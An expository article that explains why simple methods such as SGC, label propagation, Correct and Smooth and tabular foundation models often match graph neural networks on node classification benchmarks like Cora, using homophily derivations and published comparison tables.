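Edge homophily in Cora is 0.81, so about four in five citations join papers on the same topic. On such a graph, a node's neighbours are good evidence of its class, and even crude ways of combining that evidence work well. Several methods that do little more than combine this evidence have matched the GNNs of their time on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed.

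### A vote among neighbours

Suppose a graph has two equally large classes, and each neighbour of a node shares the node's class with probability $h$, independently of the other neighbours. If the classes of three neighbours are known, a majority vote among them is right when all three agree with the node or exactly two do:

$$P = h^3 + 3h^2(1-h)$$

At $h = 0.8$ this is 0.512 + 0.384, so the vote is right 89.6% of the time, compared with 80% for a single neighbour. At $h = 0.5$ the neighbours carry no information, and the vote is right 50% of the time regardless of the number of neighbours.

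| Neighbours voting | h = 0.5 | h = 0.6 | h = 0.8 | h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 64.8% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 68.3% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 11 | 50.0% | 75.3% | 98.8% | >99.9% |

The vote is more likely to be right when there are more classes, because the neighbours whose labels differ from the node's also tend to have different labels from each other. With seven equally large classes, $h = 0.5$ and random tie-breaking, a vote among three neighbours gives the right label about 60% of the time.

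Assuming that every node has the same $h$ overestimates how accurate voting is. If half the nodes had $h = 1$ and the other half $h = 0.6$, the average would still be 0.8, but a vote of three would be right only 82.4% of the time.

A bigger problem is that most neighbours have no known label. A paper in Cora has 3.9 neighbours on average, and the standard training set contains 5.2% of the papers. If the training papers were spread evenly over the graph, a paper with four neighbours would have an 81% chance of having no labelled neighbour. A classifier therefore has to use labels from further away or the features of unlabelled neighbours.

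### Averaging features

Suppose each node has a single feature, drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and mean $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. The larger $\mu/\sigma$ is, the better the feature separates the classes.

Now replace each node's feature with the average over its $d$ neighbours. For a node in the positive class, a neighbour's feature has the expected value $h\mu - (1-h)\mu = (2h-1)\mu$. Its variance is $\sigma^2 + 4h(1-h)\mu^2$, where the second term comes from not knowing which class the neighbour belongs to. Averaging over $d$ independent neighbours keeps the expected value and divides the variance by $d$. The separation is therefore multiplied by

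$$\frac{(2h-1)\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1 + 4h(1-h)\,\mu^2/\sigma^2}}$$

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is the gain from averaging out noise, and $2h-1$ is the loss from mixing the two classes. For a weak feature with $\mu = \sigma/2$, the formula gives these values. The middle column is for an equal-weight average of the node's own feature and its neighbours' features, which is closer to what a GCN does.

| h | 4 neighbours | 4 neighbours and the node itself | 16 neighbours |
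|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.45 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| 0.9 | 1.53 | 1.81 | 3.07 |

At $h = 0.8$, four neighbours alone predict a node's class only slightly better than its own feature does, and at $h = 0.6$ they do much worse. Thresholding the raw feature at zero classifies 69.1% of nodes correctly. Averaging the node with its four neighbours raises this to 76.4% at $h = 0.8$ and lowers it to 64.4% at $h = 0.6$. So homophily has to be fairly high before averaging helps, unless nodes have many neighbours.

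Averaging also helps less when the features are already good. With $\mu = 2\sigma$, the raw feature classifies 97.7% of nodes correctly, and averaging four neighbours at $h = 0.8$ reduces the separation to 0.64 times its original value. In Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, a paper's words are a noisy sign of its topic and there are few labels to learn from, so averaging can help a lot.

The derivation assumes equally large classes, equal variances, the same degree for every node, and features that depend only on a node's own class. The 2023 model of Luan and colleagues is similar but fixes the number of agreeing neighbours at exactly $hd$. This removes the uncertainty about the neighbours' classes, so with equal variances and degrees the factor is $(2h-1)\sqrt{d}$, or 1.2 instead of 1.11 for four neighbours at $h = 0.8$. The factor is negative below $h = 0.5$, but a trained classifier can reverse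 the sign, so in this model an average over neighbours alone works as well at $h = 0.2$ as at $h = 0.8$.

Repeated averaging reaches more nodes, but the farther ones are less likely to share the starting node's class. With two classes, if each step stays within the same class with probability $h$, a node $k$ steps away shares the starting node's class with probability $\left(1 + (2h-1)^k\right)/2$. At $h = 0.8$ this is 0.80 after one step, 0.68 after two and 0.61 after three. This fits Kipf and Welling's finding that two or three GCN layers worked best.

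### Smoothing as a low-pass filter

The same effect can be described in terms of frequencies, as in signal processing. A low-pass filter for sound keeps slow vibrations and dampens fast ones. On a graph, a signal is a set of node values, and it is slow if the values change little between neighbouring nodes and fast if they change a lot. *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2019) showed that the GCN's averaging step acts as a low-pass filter in this sense.

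Take the GCN's averaging matrix $\hat{A}$ and define $L = I - \hat{A}$, a version of the graph Laplacian. For a signal $x$ with one value per node,

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{\{u,v\} \in E} \left(\frac{x_u}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u}} - \frac{x_v}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v}}\right)^2$$

This is a sum of squared differences across edges, so it is small for signals that change little between neighbors. The eigenvectors of $L$ are the graph's basic signals, and their eigenvalues $\lambda$ are the frequencies. Each feature column is a mixture of these signals. Since $\hat{A} = I - L$, averaging $K$ times multiplies the part with frequency $\lambda$ by $(1-\lambda)^K$.

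For the graph of six papers from the first section, the frequencies are 0, 0.14, 0.83, 1, 1 and 1.19. The signal with frequency 0 has the same sign on all six papers, so it does not distinguish the classes. The signal with frequency 0.14 is positive on the three neural networks papers and negative on the three genetic algorithms papers, so its sign separates the two subjects exactly. Two rounds of averaging keep 74% of this signal but less than 4% of each of the four higher-frequency signals.

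In a homophilous graph, most edges join nodes of the same class, so the class labels form a low-frequency signal. Quirks of vocabulary differ from paper to paper, so this noise is spread over all frequencies. The filter therefore removes most of the noise and keeps most of the signal. But if two papers A and B had different labels, the same neighbours and a citation between them, a single round of filtering would give them the same value and destroy the signal that distinguishes them.

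Adding self-loops to the graph helps smoothing weaken the fastest signals. Without them, frequencies can reach 2, where $(1-\lambda)^K$ is 1 or −1, so the fastest signals keep their full strength and change sign if $K$ is odd. On Cora, self-loops lower the highest frequency from 2 to about 1.5, where two rounds of smoothing leave a quarter of the signal. When Wu and colleagues left out the self-loops, validation accuracy dropped sharply for odd $K$.

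### SGC, a GCN without its nonlinearities

If averaging does most of the work, the rest of the GCN may be unnecessary on these datasets. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing the nonlinear function between the layers. Without its ReLU, Kipf and Welling's two-layer model becomes

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\hat{A} X W^{(0)} W^{(1)}\right)$$

The product of two weight matrices is just another matrix, so one matrix $W$ can replace both. With $K$ layers, and with $S$ as Wu and colleagues' name for $\hat{A}$, the result is

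$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(S^K X W\right)$$

This model is called Simple Graph Convolution (SGC). The smoothed features $S^K X$ involve no learned weights, so they can be computed once, before training. The only trained part is logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, applied to each row. On Cora, excluding biases, a GCN with 16 hidden units has 23,040 weights and SGC has 10,031.

These are the results from 2019 on the standard split, with accuracies averaged over ten runs:

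| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, accuracy | 81.4% | 70.9% | 79.0% |
| GAT, accuracy | 83.3% | 72.6% | 78.5% |
| SGC, accuracy | 81.0% | 71.9% | 78.9% |
| GCN, training time | 0.49 s | 0.59 s | 8.31 s |
| GAT, training time | 63.10 s | 118.10 s | 121.74 s |
| SGC, training time | 0.13 s | 0.14 s | 0.29 s |

SGC's accuracy was within half a percentage point of the GCN's on Cora and Pubmed and a point higher on Citeseer. It trained about four times as fast on Cora and Citeseer and 29 times as fast on Pubmed. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead on Citeseer to less overfitting, since SGC has fewer weights. The lead may also be partly due to tuning, because they searched 60 settings of SGC's one regularization parameter on each dataset but ran the GCN from its released code.

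With ten random training sets instead of the standard one, SGC and the GCN differed by at most 0.7 points on each dataset, while their accuracy varied between training sets by 1.2 to 3.9 points (one standard deviation). The number of labels also made little difference to the gap between the models. On Cora, they were within half a point of each other both with one label per class, where they scored about 33%, and with 80, where they scored about 90%.

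GAT beat SGC by 2.3 points on Cora, so the tie between SGC and GCN doesn't extend to every GNN. The tie also holds only for GCN as people ran it in 2019. Luo and colleagues' retuned GCN scores four points above SGC on Cora.

### Label propagation

Label propagation, which is older than GNNs, smooths the known labels instead of the features. In one version from 2003, labelled nodes keep their labels and every other node repeatedly takes the average of its neighbours' values until nothing changes.

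In the six-paper graph, paper A is labeled neural networks, which counts as 1, and paper F is labeled genetic algorithms, which counts as −1. The other four start at 0. After one round, B is at 0.50, C at 0.33, D at −0.33 and E at −0.50. The values settle at 0.71 for B, 0.43 for C, −0.43 for D and −0.71 for E. All four signs match the correct labels, even though the method doesn't use the papers' text.

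A variant from 2004, often called label spreading, lets the labelled nodes change too:

$$G^{(t+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,G^{(0)} + \alpha\, S\, G^{(t)}$$

$G$ has one row per node and one column per class. $G^{(0)}$ has a 1 for each known label and 0 everywhere else. Here, $S$ is the averaging matrix without self-loops. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far a label's influence extends.

Label propagation has no weights to train. It depends entirely on homophily and also needs enough labels. In Kipf and Welling's comparison, its accuracy was 13.5 points lower than the GCN's on Cora and 25 lower on Citeseer.

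### Correct and Smooth

*Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2020) combines word features and label propagation in a three-step method called Correct and Smooth.

1. **Base prediction.** A linear classifier or a small MLP predicts class probabilities $Z$ for each node from its features. The classifier passes no messages, but most versions add a few columns to the features that describe each node's position in the graph (a spectral embedding).
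2. **Correct.** On each training node, the true label minus the prediction gives the error. All other nodes start with an error of zero. Label spreading then carries the errors along the edges, and the method adds the spread errors to the predictions. (Huang and colleagues' formula has the error the other way round, as prediction minus label, but adding that would make the predictions worse.)
3. **Smooth.** The training nodes get their true labels back, the other nodes keep their corrected predictions, and label spreading runs again on the result. Each node's highest value is its predicted class.

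The second step assumes that connected nodes tend to have similar errors. If the base classifier gives one paper too low a probability of being about genetic algorithms, it has probably done the same for the papers that cite it. Spreading the errors shrinks them, so they need rescaling. One version rescales each node's spread error to the average size of the errors on the training nodes. Another keeps the training nodes' errors fixed, sets every other node's error to the average of its neighbours' errors, and multiplies the result by a number chosen on the validation set.

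For example, a useless base classifier might give each of the six papers a 60% chance of being about neural networks. The error is then +0.4 on A and −0.6 on F. If these two errors stay fixed and the other papers average their neighbours' errors, B ends up with +0.26, C with +0.11, D with −0.31 and E with −0.46. The corrected probabilities are 86%, 71%, 29% and 14%, so a 50% threshold classifies all four papers correctly. These are the earlier label propagation values, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the base classifier has learned something from the words, the corrected probabilities combine that with the labels spread through the graph.

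Huang and colleagues compared their best version on each dataset with the best GNN result of the time:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in number of weights | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | +1.09 | −98.4% | 0.5 s |
| Citeseer | −0.69 | −89.7% | 0.5 s |
| Pubmed | −0.30 | −96.0% | 0.9 s |
| WikiCS | +2.03 | −84.9% | 7.1 s |
| ogbn-arxiv | +0.97 | −84.9% | 9.9 s |
| ogbn-products | +1.53 | −93.5% | 170.6 s |

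WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles. The method also did better on three smaller datasets, an email network, a student social network and a map of US counties, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. It did worse only on Citeseer and Pubmed, by less than a point, and accuracy typically varied by up to a point between splits. On ogbn-products, it used about 15 times fewer weights than the GNN. The figure in the abstract is 137 times, perhaps for a smaller version of the method or a larger GNN.

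These results aren't directly comparable with SGC's, because Huang and colleagues used 60% of the papers in each citation network for training, which is about 1,600 labels in Cora instead of 140. The average paper in Cora then has more than two labelled neighbours, which helps label propagation. Correct and Smooth also takes the training labels as input when it classifies neighbouring nodes, whereas a standard GNN only learns from them. Huang and colleagues consider this direct use of labels the main source of their gains. Their two post-processing steps also improved GNNs, but only modestly, so a GNN probably captures much of the same information through the features.

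### Fixed averages with a stronger classifier

SGC dates from 2019 and Correct and Smooth from 2020, and GNNs have improved since then, mostly through better tuning. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz (2026), in *Fixed Aggregation Features Can Rival GNNs*, repeated the experiment against tuned GNNs. For each node, they computed fixed summaries of its neighbours' features, such as the mean, sum, maximum and minimum, then repeated this on the summaries for several steps. They concatenated all of these with the node's own features and trained an MLP on the result.

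The MLP roughly matched or beat tuned versions of the GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE on 12 of 14 datasets. On the co-purchase graph Amazon-Computers, it scored 94.0%, against 93.9% for the best GNN. The count of 12 is a little generous because it includes Citeseer, where the MLP scored 70.5% and the GCN 72.7%. The MLP clearly failed on the other two datasets, Roman-Empire and Minesweeper. On Roman-Empire, the best version with fixed summaries reached 80.3%, against 91.1% for the GCN.

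Two of SGC's simplifications no longer worked well. A linear classifier on the same rows did consistently worse than the MLP, and so did an MLP given only the last round of summaries, the only round SGC uses. SGC's fixed averaging worked much better. The mean alone was often among the best summaries, and on many datasets accuracy peaked at two steps.

Some of the 12 datasets have low homophily. On one of these, Amazon-Ratings, the MLP scored 55.1%, close to GAT's 55.5%. In the averaging model above, blending a node's own feature with those of unlike neighbours destroys information. The MLP may have avoided this loss because Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz kept the two in separate columns, so it could weight them separately or ignore the neighbours.

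### Tabular foundation models

A more recent version of this idea requires no training on the graph. A tabular foundation model is a transformer trained on millions of synthetic tables to predict a missing column. Given a new table with labels for some rows, it predicts the missing labels in one pass, without changing its weights. TabPFN is the best-known example. Researchers apply such a model to node classification by making each node a row and adding columns that describe the node's surroundings.

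Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) did this on twelve datasets in *Can TabPFN Compete with GNNs for Node Classification via Graph Tabularization?* Their extra columns hold counts of neighbours and triangles, measures of how central the node is, coordinates for its position in the graph and, optionally, SGC's smoothed features. In the table below, the first six datasets are homophilous and the last six are not. Values are accuracies in percent, and the last column gives those of the tuned GCN from Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz where they tested it.

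| Dataset | GCN | GAT | TabPFN, own features only | TabPFN with graph columns | Tuned GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6 | 83.0 | 57.3 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| Citeseer | 71.6 | 72.1 | 51.5 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Pubmed | 78.8 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 82.7 | 80.0 |
| WikiCS | 77.5 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Amazon-Computers | 89.7 | 90.8 | 76.7 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| Amazon-Photo | 92.7 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 95.8 |
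| Chameleon | 41.3 | 39.2 | 45.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Squirrel | 38.7 | 35.6 | 37.5 | 46.7 | 44.3 |
| Actor | 25.9 | 27.8 | 36.4 | 37.2 | – |
| Cornell | 43.8 | 54.6 | 72.7 | 74.1 | – |
| Texas | 59.7 | 60.5 | 79.2 | 80.8 | – |
| Wisconsin | 47.7 | 44.3 | 82.6 | 85.1 | – |

With the graph columns, TabPFN matched the GCN and GAT on Citeseer, scored between them on Cora, and beat both on nine of the other ten datasets. The columns added 25 points on Cora but less than 3 on Actor, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, where a node's own features already determine most of the result.

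On the eight datasets with values for both, TabPFN beats the tuned GCN only on Pubmed, Chameleon and Squirrel, though the splits may not match exactly on every dataset. Weak baselines are common in this line of work. *Bringing Graphs to the Table* (Hayler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a similar method, TAG, improved average accuracy on 28 datasets from 65.8% to 73.1%. But the GAT in its comparison scored 63.9% on Citeseer, almost nine points below the GAT in the SGC paper. TAG scored 68.1%, which is also below the SGC paper's GAT.

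In *Valid for Free*, Nguyen, Phung and colleagues (2026) gave a model called TabICL each node's features, the averages of those features over its neighbours one and two steps away, and the labels of half the nodes. (On the larger graphs, the model could take only 5,000 labelled rows.) Across six homophilous and four low-homophily datasets, its mean accuracy was 77.8%, the highest of the eight models they compared, which included GAT. The GCN's mean was 75.2%, and TabICL's was 73.3% without the neighbour averages.

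NodePFN, from *Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), learns from synthetic graphs instead of tables and has message passing built in. It also needs no training on the graph it classifies. On 13 datasets grouped as homophilous, its mean accuracy was higher than the GCN's and GAT's, but only because of three small airport networks that have no node features beyond an identifier. On the other ten, the means calculated from the published scores are 78.8% for NodePFN, 79.1% for the GCN and 79.8% for GAT. One would expect such close results if simple smoothing captures most of the useful information in these graphs.

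### What follows from a tie

When a simple model and a complex one score the same on a dataset, this suggests that the score doesn't depend on what the simple model leaves out. SGC leaves out the nonlinear layers, so its tie with the 2019 GCN shows that a linear classifier on smoothed word features was enough for that score. TabPFN leaves out learned message passing but is itself a large and powerful classifier, so its results on Cora suggest that the averaging needs no training on the graph, not that the whole task is simple.

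A tie can also mean that the complex model failed to use its capacity. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz leave open whether most of the useful information in current benchmarks lies within one or two steps or GNNs are bad at learning anything better than a mean or a sum. For the second explanation, they cite earlier findings that GAT has trouble ignoring unhelpful neighbours. Their own method improved on most datasets when they removed edges between dissimilar nodes by hand and added summaries of the resulting graph. GAT should in principle be able to learn something like this by itself, so a better-trained model might still outperform the others on a dataset where all current models tie.

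A tie between models on one task is little evidence of how they compare on others, as results in the SGC paper show. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) is a GNN designed to tell apart graph structures that a GCN confuses. On Cora it scored 77.6%, more than three points below SGC, which Wu and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Anyone choosing a model by its Cora score would have rejected GIN. But on classifying whole graphs, such as molecules, a model built on SGC matched its GCN counterpart and was far behind GIN. On QM8, a dataset of molecular properties, SGC's average error was 0.03, three times that of two more complex models, one of which had scored below SGC on all three citation networks.

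Within node-level prediction, too, the best model depends on the dataset. Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, compared several foundation models with eight GNN variants on ten newer datasets, four for classification and six for regression. They gave each GNN 100 rounds of tuning, so weak baselines are less of a concern. A frozen tabular model with graph-derived columns beat every GNN on seven of the ten datasets. But on hm-categories, a classification dataset, it scored 58.1%, while the best GNN, a version of GAT, scored 73.5%. It was also clearly behind on twitch-views, a regression dataset. Training it further on the target graphs did not close either gap.

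The best model on hm-categories was GraphPFN, a foundation model with built-in message passing. Training on the graph raised its score from 55.3% to 78.7%, a gain of 23 points. TabPFN gained about as much on Cora from the ready-made graph columns.

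## When node features alone decide the result

Models can also score the same because a node's own features are enough to predict its class. The edges then add little, and a GNN may score no better than an MLP. Homophily can't show this, because it depends only on the edges and the classes.

### Two sources of evidence

Suppose a graph has two classes, the features point to the right class for 95% of nodes, and a vote among neighbours does so for 90%, with independent errors. Where the two disagree, the features are right more often (9.5% of all nodes, against 4.5% for the vote). The best rule is therefore to follow the features every time, and accuracy stays at 95%. If the features were right for only 60% of nodes, the best rule would be to follow the vote, and the graph would add 30 points. The vote is equally reliable in both cases. (A classifier that knows how sure it is can do slightly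 better, by following the vote only where the features are ambiguous.)

Real datasets cover all four combinations of good or poor features with helpful or unhelpful edges. Choi, Kang and colleagues reported the accuracies below for TabPFN, first with only a node's own features and then with the graph columns added.

| | Edges are a good guide to the class | Edges help little |
|---|---|---|
| **Features are a good guide** | Amazon-Photo: 93.3% → 93.6% | Wisconsin: 82.6% → 85.1% |
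| **Features are a poor guide** | Cora: 57.3% → 82.0% | Actor: 36.4% → 37.2% |

Amazon-Photo and Cora have almost the same edge homophily, 0.83 and 0.81, but the graph adds 0.3 points on Amazon-Photo and 24.7 on Cora. The edges of Amazon-Photo do carry information. Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, quote an accuracy of 83.9% for a version of label propagation, which doesn't use the features. But the features make nearly all of that information redundant. The right-hand column is less certain, since a small gain shows only that these particular graph columns didn't help much.

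### Few labels and many

Cora's features are a poor guide partly because the standard training set is so small. The next table compares the MLP and the GCN with 20 labels per class and with much larger training sets. The scores for 20 labels per class come from Kipf and Welling's paper. For the larger sets, the Citeseer and Pubmed scores come from *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021), and the Cora scores come from *Beyond Fixed Features* (Maji, Gaur and Durai, 2026). These Cora scores are macro F1 scores, which give rare classes the same weight as common ones. All the others are accuracies.

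| Dataset | MLP, 20 per class | GCN, 20 per class | Gap | MLP, many labels | GCN, many labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 55.1 | 81.5 | 26.4 | 73.4 | 85.9 | 12.5 |
| Citeseer | 46.5 | 70.3 | 23.8 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 4.1 |
| Pubmed | 71.4 | 79.0 | 7.6 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 0.7 |

The GCN's lead over feature-only baselines shrinks on all three datasets and almost disappears on Pubmed. The change on Citeseer is smaller than it looks, because with 20 labels per class the GCN led a better feature-only baseline by only 13 points.

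Extra labels help the MLP more than the GCN because the MLP has to learn how each word relates to a paper's class from the labelled papers alone. If a word occurs in 1% of papers, independently of the others, there is a 24% chance that none of Cora's 140 training papers contains it, in which case the MLP learns nothing about it. A GCN that averages once over each paper's neighbours (3.9 on average) includes the words of up to 686 papers in the 140 training rows, which reduces the chance of missing the word to as little as 0.1%. Averaging partly makes up for the shortage of labels. With 1,600 labelled papers, the MLP would almost never miss such a word either.

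The GCN also has an advantage that doesn't depend on the number of labels. Even a classifier that had learned exactly how every word relates to a paper's class could fail on a paper with no words that indicate its class, and the neighbours' words would still help. This is probably why the GCN stays clearly ahead on Cora. On Pubmed, a paper's 500 word weights seem to be nearly enough to classify it.

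Edges can add useful information even when a GCN scores about the same as an MLP. Ma and colleagues trained a model that takes a weighted sum of the outputs of a GCN and an MLP. It scored 89.8% on Pubmed, above both the GCN's 88.5% and the MLP's 87.8%. A GCN blends a paper's own words with those of its neighbours, and the information lost in blending can offset about as much as the neighbours add. The scores of Maji and colleagues fit this explanation. On Pubmed, their MLP scored 87.4 and their GCN 87.6, but a GCN with separate weights for the node itself scored 88.8.

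When labels are plentiful, the graph can improve predictions more than the GCN's shrinking lead suggests, because methods such as Correct and Smooth use the neighbours' labels directly.

### Adding features a hundred at a time

Katsman and colleagues argued in 2024 that the graph adds little on five of seven popular datasets: Amazon-Computers, Amazon-Photo, Coauthor-CS, Coauthor-Physics and Pubmed. They tuned an MLP with an automated search and compared it with GNN scores from earlier papers. On Amazon-Computers, the tuned MLP scored 82.6%, level with the GCN and up from a previously published MLP score of 44.9%. On Coauthor-Physics, it scored 94.8%, against 92.8% for the GCN, and only one GNN in the comparison did better. On Cora, it was still about 12 points behind the GCN.

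The MLP and GNN scores are probably not directly comparable. On Pubmed, the tuned MLP scored 86.8% and the GCN 78.8%. The MLP probably had a much larger training set, because its score is close to what an MLP gets with many labels, while the GCN's score is close to what a GCN gets with 60 labels. The GNN scores also came from older papers with less tuning.

Their feature study is more informative, because they tuned both models themselves. They made versions of Amazon-Computers with the same graph but between 100 and 700 of its 767 features, in steps of 100. With 100 features, the GCN scored above 85% and the MLP was more than 30 points behind. Adding features improved the GCN slightly and the MLP much more, which narrowed the gap to under 6 points.

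| Dataset | Gap between GCN and MLP as features are added |
|---|---|
| Amazon-Computers | from over 30 points to under 6 |
| Amazon-Photo, Citeseer | shrinks considerably |
| Pubmed | closes |
| Coauthor-Physics | closes at about 7,000 of 8,415 features |
| Coauthor-CS | MLP ahead from about 5,000 of 6,805 features |
| Cora | stays at 15 to 20 points beyond 600 of 1,433 features |

The MLP and the GCN tied at 82.6% on Amazon-Computers, but the GCN led by almost 6 points once it had the same tuning. In later results, Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz's tuned GCN is 11 points ahead of this MLP, and TabPFN gained 16 points from graph columns. Amazon-Computers is therefore a poor example of a dataset that doesn't need the graph, although Amazon-Photo and the two co-authorship graphs remain plausible examples.

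Katsman and colleagues conclude that information about the graph "leaks" into the features. In the co-authorship graphs, it could easily leak this way because an author's features are the keywords of their papers, so the keywords of a joint paper appear in the rows of all its authors. But the experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that more words provide more information about the class. If an MLP can predict a product's category from the product's own words, it doesn't need information from the neighbours, whether or not those words also indicate which products are neighbours.

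### Datasets that require the graph

To make a dataset on which a model using only node features must fail, Katsman and colleagues generated a graph of 1,000 nodes with four neighbours each on average. They used the Watts–Strogatz method, which links nodes to their nearest neighbours on a ring and then moves some links to random nodes. Each node's features are 1,000 random numbers unrelated to the graph. The nodes have no classes, so the task is link prediction, or deciding whether two nodes share an edge. The score is ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a linked pair above an unlinked one, and guessing gives 50%. The MLP scored 49.1% and the GCN 54.7%.

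They then built the graph into the features by degrees. One node gets a random vector, and the procedure moves outwards from it step by step. Each new node $v$ gets

$$x_v = \gamma\, x_{\text{parent}(v)} + z$$

where the parent is the neighbour through which the procedure reached $v$, and $z$ is fresh noise. The larger $\gamma$ is, the more similar linked nodes are. As $\gamma$ grew from 0.2 to 1, the MLP overtook the GCN's 54.7% and levelled off at about 60% from $\gamma = 0.6$. This shows that features can replace a graph if they contain traces of its edges, which the feature study could only suggest. It also means that only the version with purely random features strictly requires the graph, and there the GCN barely beat guessing.

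Of the real datasets, they recommend Cora and three social networks. These are the link prediction scores for the social networks:

| Dataset | MLP | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Musae-Twitch | 56.5 | 82.8 |
| Twitch-PTBR | 60.1 | 85.4 |
| Musae-Facebook | 50.3 | 90.6 |

The gaps are large, but one would expect edges to help with link prediction, because the task is to predict edges. The gaps don't show that edges also help classify nodes. Cora is the only dataset on the list whose inclusion is based on node classification.

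### Shuffling the edges

Scrambling the edges tests more directly whether a model needs them. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, did this on two datasets, GossipCop and PolitiFact. Each news article has its own graph, with the article at the centre and the users who retweeted or replied to it around it. The task is to classify the whole graph as fake or real news.

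On GossipCop, an MLP that averages the features of all nodes scored 90.8%, the GCN 91.2%, and the best of five GNNs 96.1%. When Karn and Jensen rewired the edges at random, accuracy stayed above 90%. When they instead shuffled the features across the dataset, GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance accuracy. The GCN and one other model stayed at about 80%, and Karn and Jensen attributed this to differences in size between the graphs of fake and real articles.

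These graphs have little structure to destroy, since more than 75% of the nodes are one step from the centre. The same test would be harder to interpret for node classification, because a GCN that averages over random neighbours blurs each node's features. Its accuracy could fall sharply even on a dataset where the features alone are enough to predict the labels.

### Simple models on structural descriptors

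von Moos, Alain and Rieck (2026), in *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants*, compared features and structure on 26 datasets, all with whole graphs as the items to predict. A graph invariant is a number that depends only on how a graph is wired, not on how its nodes are numbered. One example is the Wiener index, the sum of the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes. It is 27 for the graph of six papers, 15 if all six papers cite each other, and 35 if they form a chain.

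The study used XGBoost, a standard model made of many decision trees, with four types of input and combinations of them:

- the sum of the node features over the whole graph (with the features of adjacent edges added, where a dataset has them)
- sums of features over neighbourhoods of growing size, which imitate message passing without any learned weights
- all the invariants
- a subset of four invariants.

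If neighbourhood sums do better than plain sums, the edges matter. If adding invariants improves the result again, structure that the neighbourhood sums don't capture may matter too. On BACE, a dataset of molecules, plain sums did as well as neighbourhood sums combined with invariants, so a more complex graph model can't improve the result much there. On QM9, another molecular dataset, the invariants helped a lot.

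XGBoost with neighbourhood sums and all the invariants was not significantly worse than the best published methods, including GNNs and graph transformers, on three established groups of datasets. On a newer group about maximum flow through a network, it beat every published model by a wide margin. It did badly on some others, such as images turned into graphs, where every graph is the same grid of pixels and so the invariants don't distinguish them.

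"Not significantly worse" is a weaker claim than "equal", and the published scores came from many different papers. The neighbourhood sums also use the edges, so the result is evidence that these datasets don't require learned message passing, but it doesn't show that the graph is unnecessary. The success of fixed neighbour averages on node classification is similar evidence.

### Changing the features changes the order

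If the features decide so much, a ranking of models could depend on which features the dataset's creators chose. Maji and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by replacing the features in rebuilt versions of Roman-Empire and Amazon-Ratings while keeping each graph fixed. Roman-Empire is a graph of words, and its original features are fastText vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs. BERT, a language model, instead gives each occurrence its own vector based on the surrounding text.

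These are the macro F1 scores on Roman-Empire. "Sep" marks versions with separate weights for the node itself, and GCNII is a deep GCN that mixes the original features back in at every layer. H2GCN, which Zhu and colleagues designed for graphs with low homophily, separately represents the node itself, its neighbours and the nodes two steps away.

| Model | fastText | BERT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
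| GAT-sep | 83.5 | 87.8 | +4.2 |
| GCN-sep | 83.4 | 85.8 | +2.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.1 | 84.9 | +6.8 |
| H2GCN | 75.3 | 84.1 | +8.8 |
| GCNII | 71.0 | 77.8 | +6.8 |
| GCN | 65.1 | 64.3 | −0.7 |
| MLP | 53.4 | 76.3 | +22.9 |
| GAT | 39.0 | 48.7 | +9.7 |

The GCN beats the MLP by almost 12 points with fastText features and loses by 12 with BERT features, but the seven GNNs rank in the same order with both. Across both datasets and all sets of features, Maji and colleagues found 12 cases in which two GNNs swapped ranks, none statistically significant. The choice of features therefore affected whether a GNN seemed worth using over an MLP much more than which GNN seemed best.

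The MLP ignores the edges, but BERT features already contain much of what message passing would have collected. Edges in Roman-Empire join words that are next to each other or grammatically linked, and BERT uses those same words to compute each vector. The MLP's gain therefore doesn't come only from better features in the usual sense. GAT-sep is still 11 points ahead of the MLP with BERT features, so the edges do add something.

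The reversal between the MLP and the GCN also depends on the GCN being weak. Rubio-Madrigal and Burkholz's tuned GCN reached 91.1% accuracy on Roman-Empire with the original features. Accuracy and macro F1 aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that a better GCN would have stayed ahead of the MLP.

On Amazon-Ratings, where the only text is a short product title, better features made less difference. The MLP's score rose from 41.3 to 44.6 and the GCN's from 44.2 to 45.3, so the GCN stayed slightly ahead.

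### Language models without the graph

A large language model can classify a node from its text without training on the dataset. In *GNN-as-Judge*, Xu and Ding (2026) gave Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, the text of web pages from Cornell and Wisconsin and a list of the five classes, such as "student" and "course". The model scored 79.8% on Cornell and 73.5% on Wisconsin. H2GCN, which used the graph and three labelled pages per class, scored 48.8% and 41.2%.

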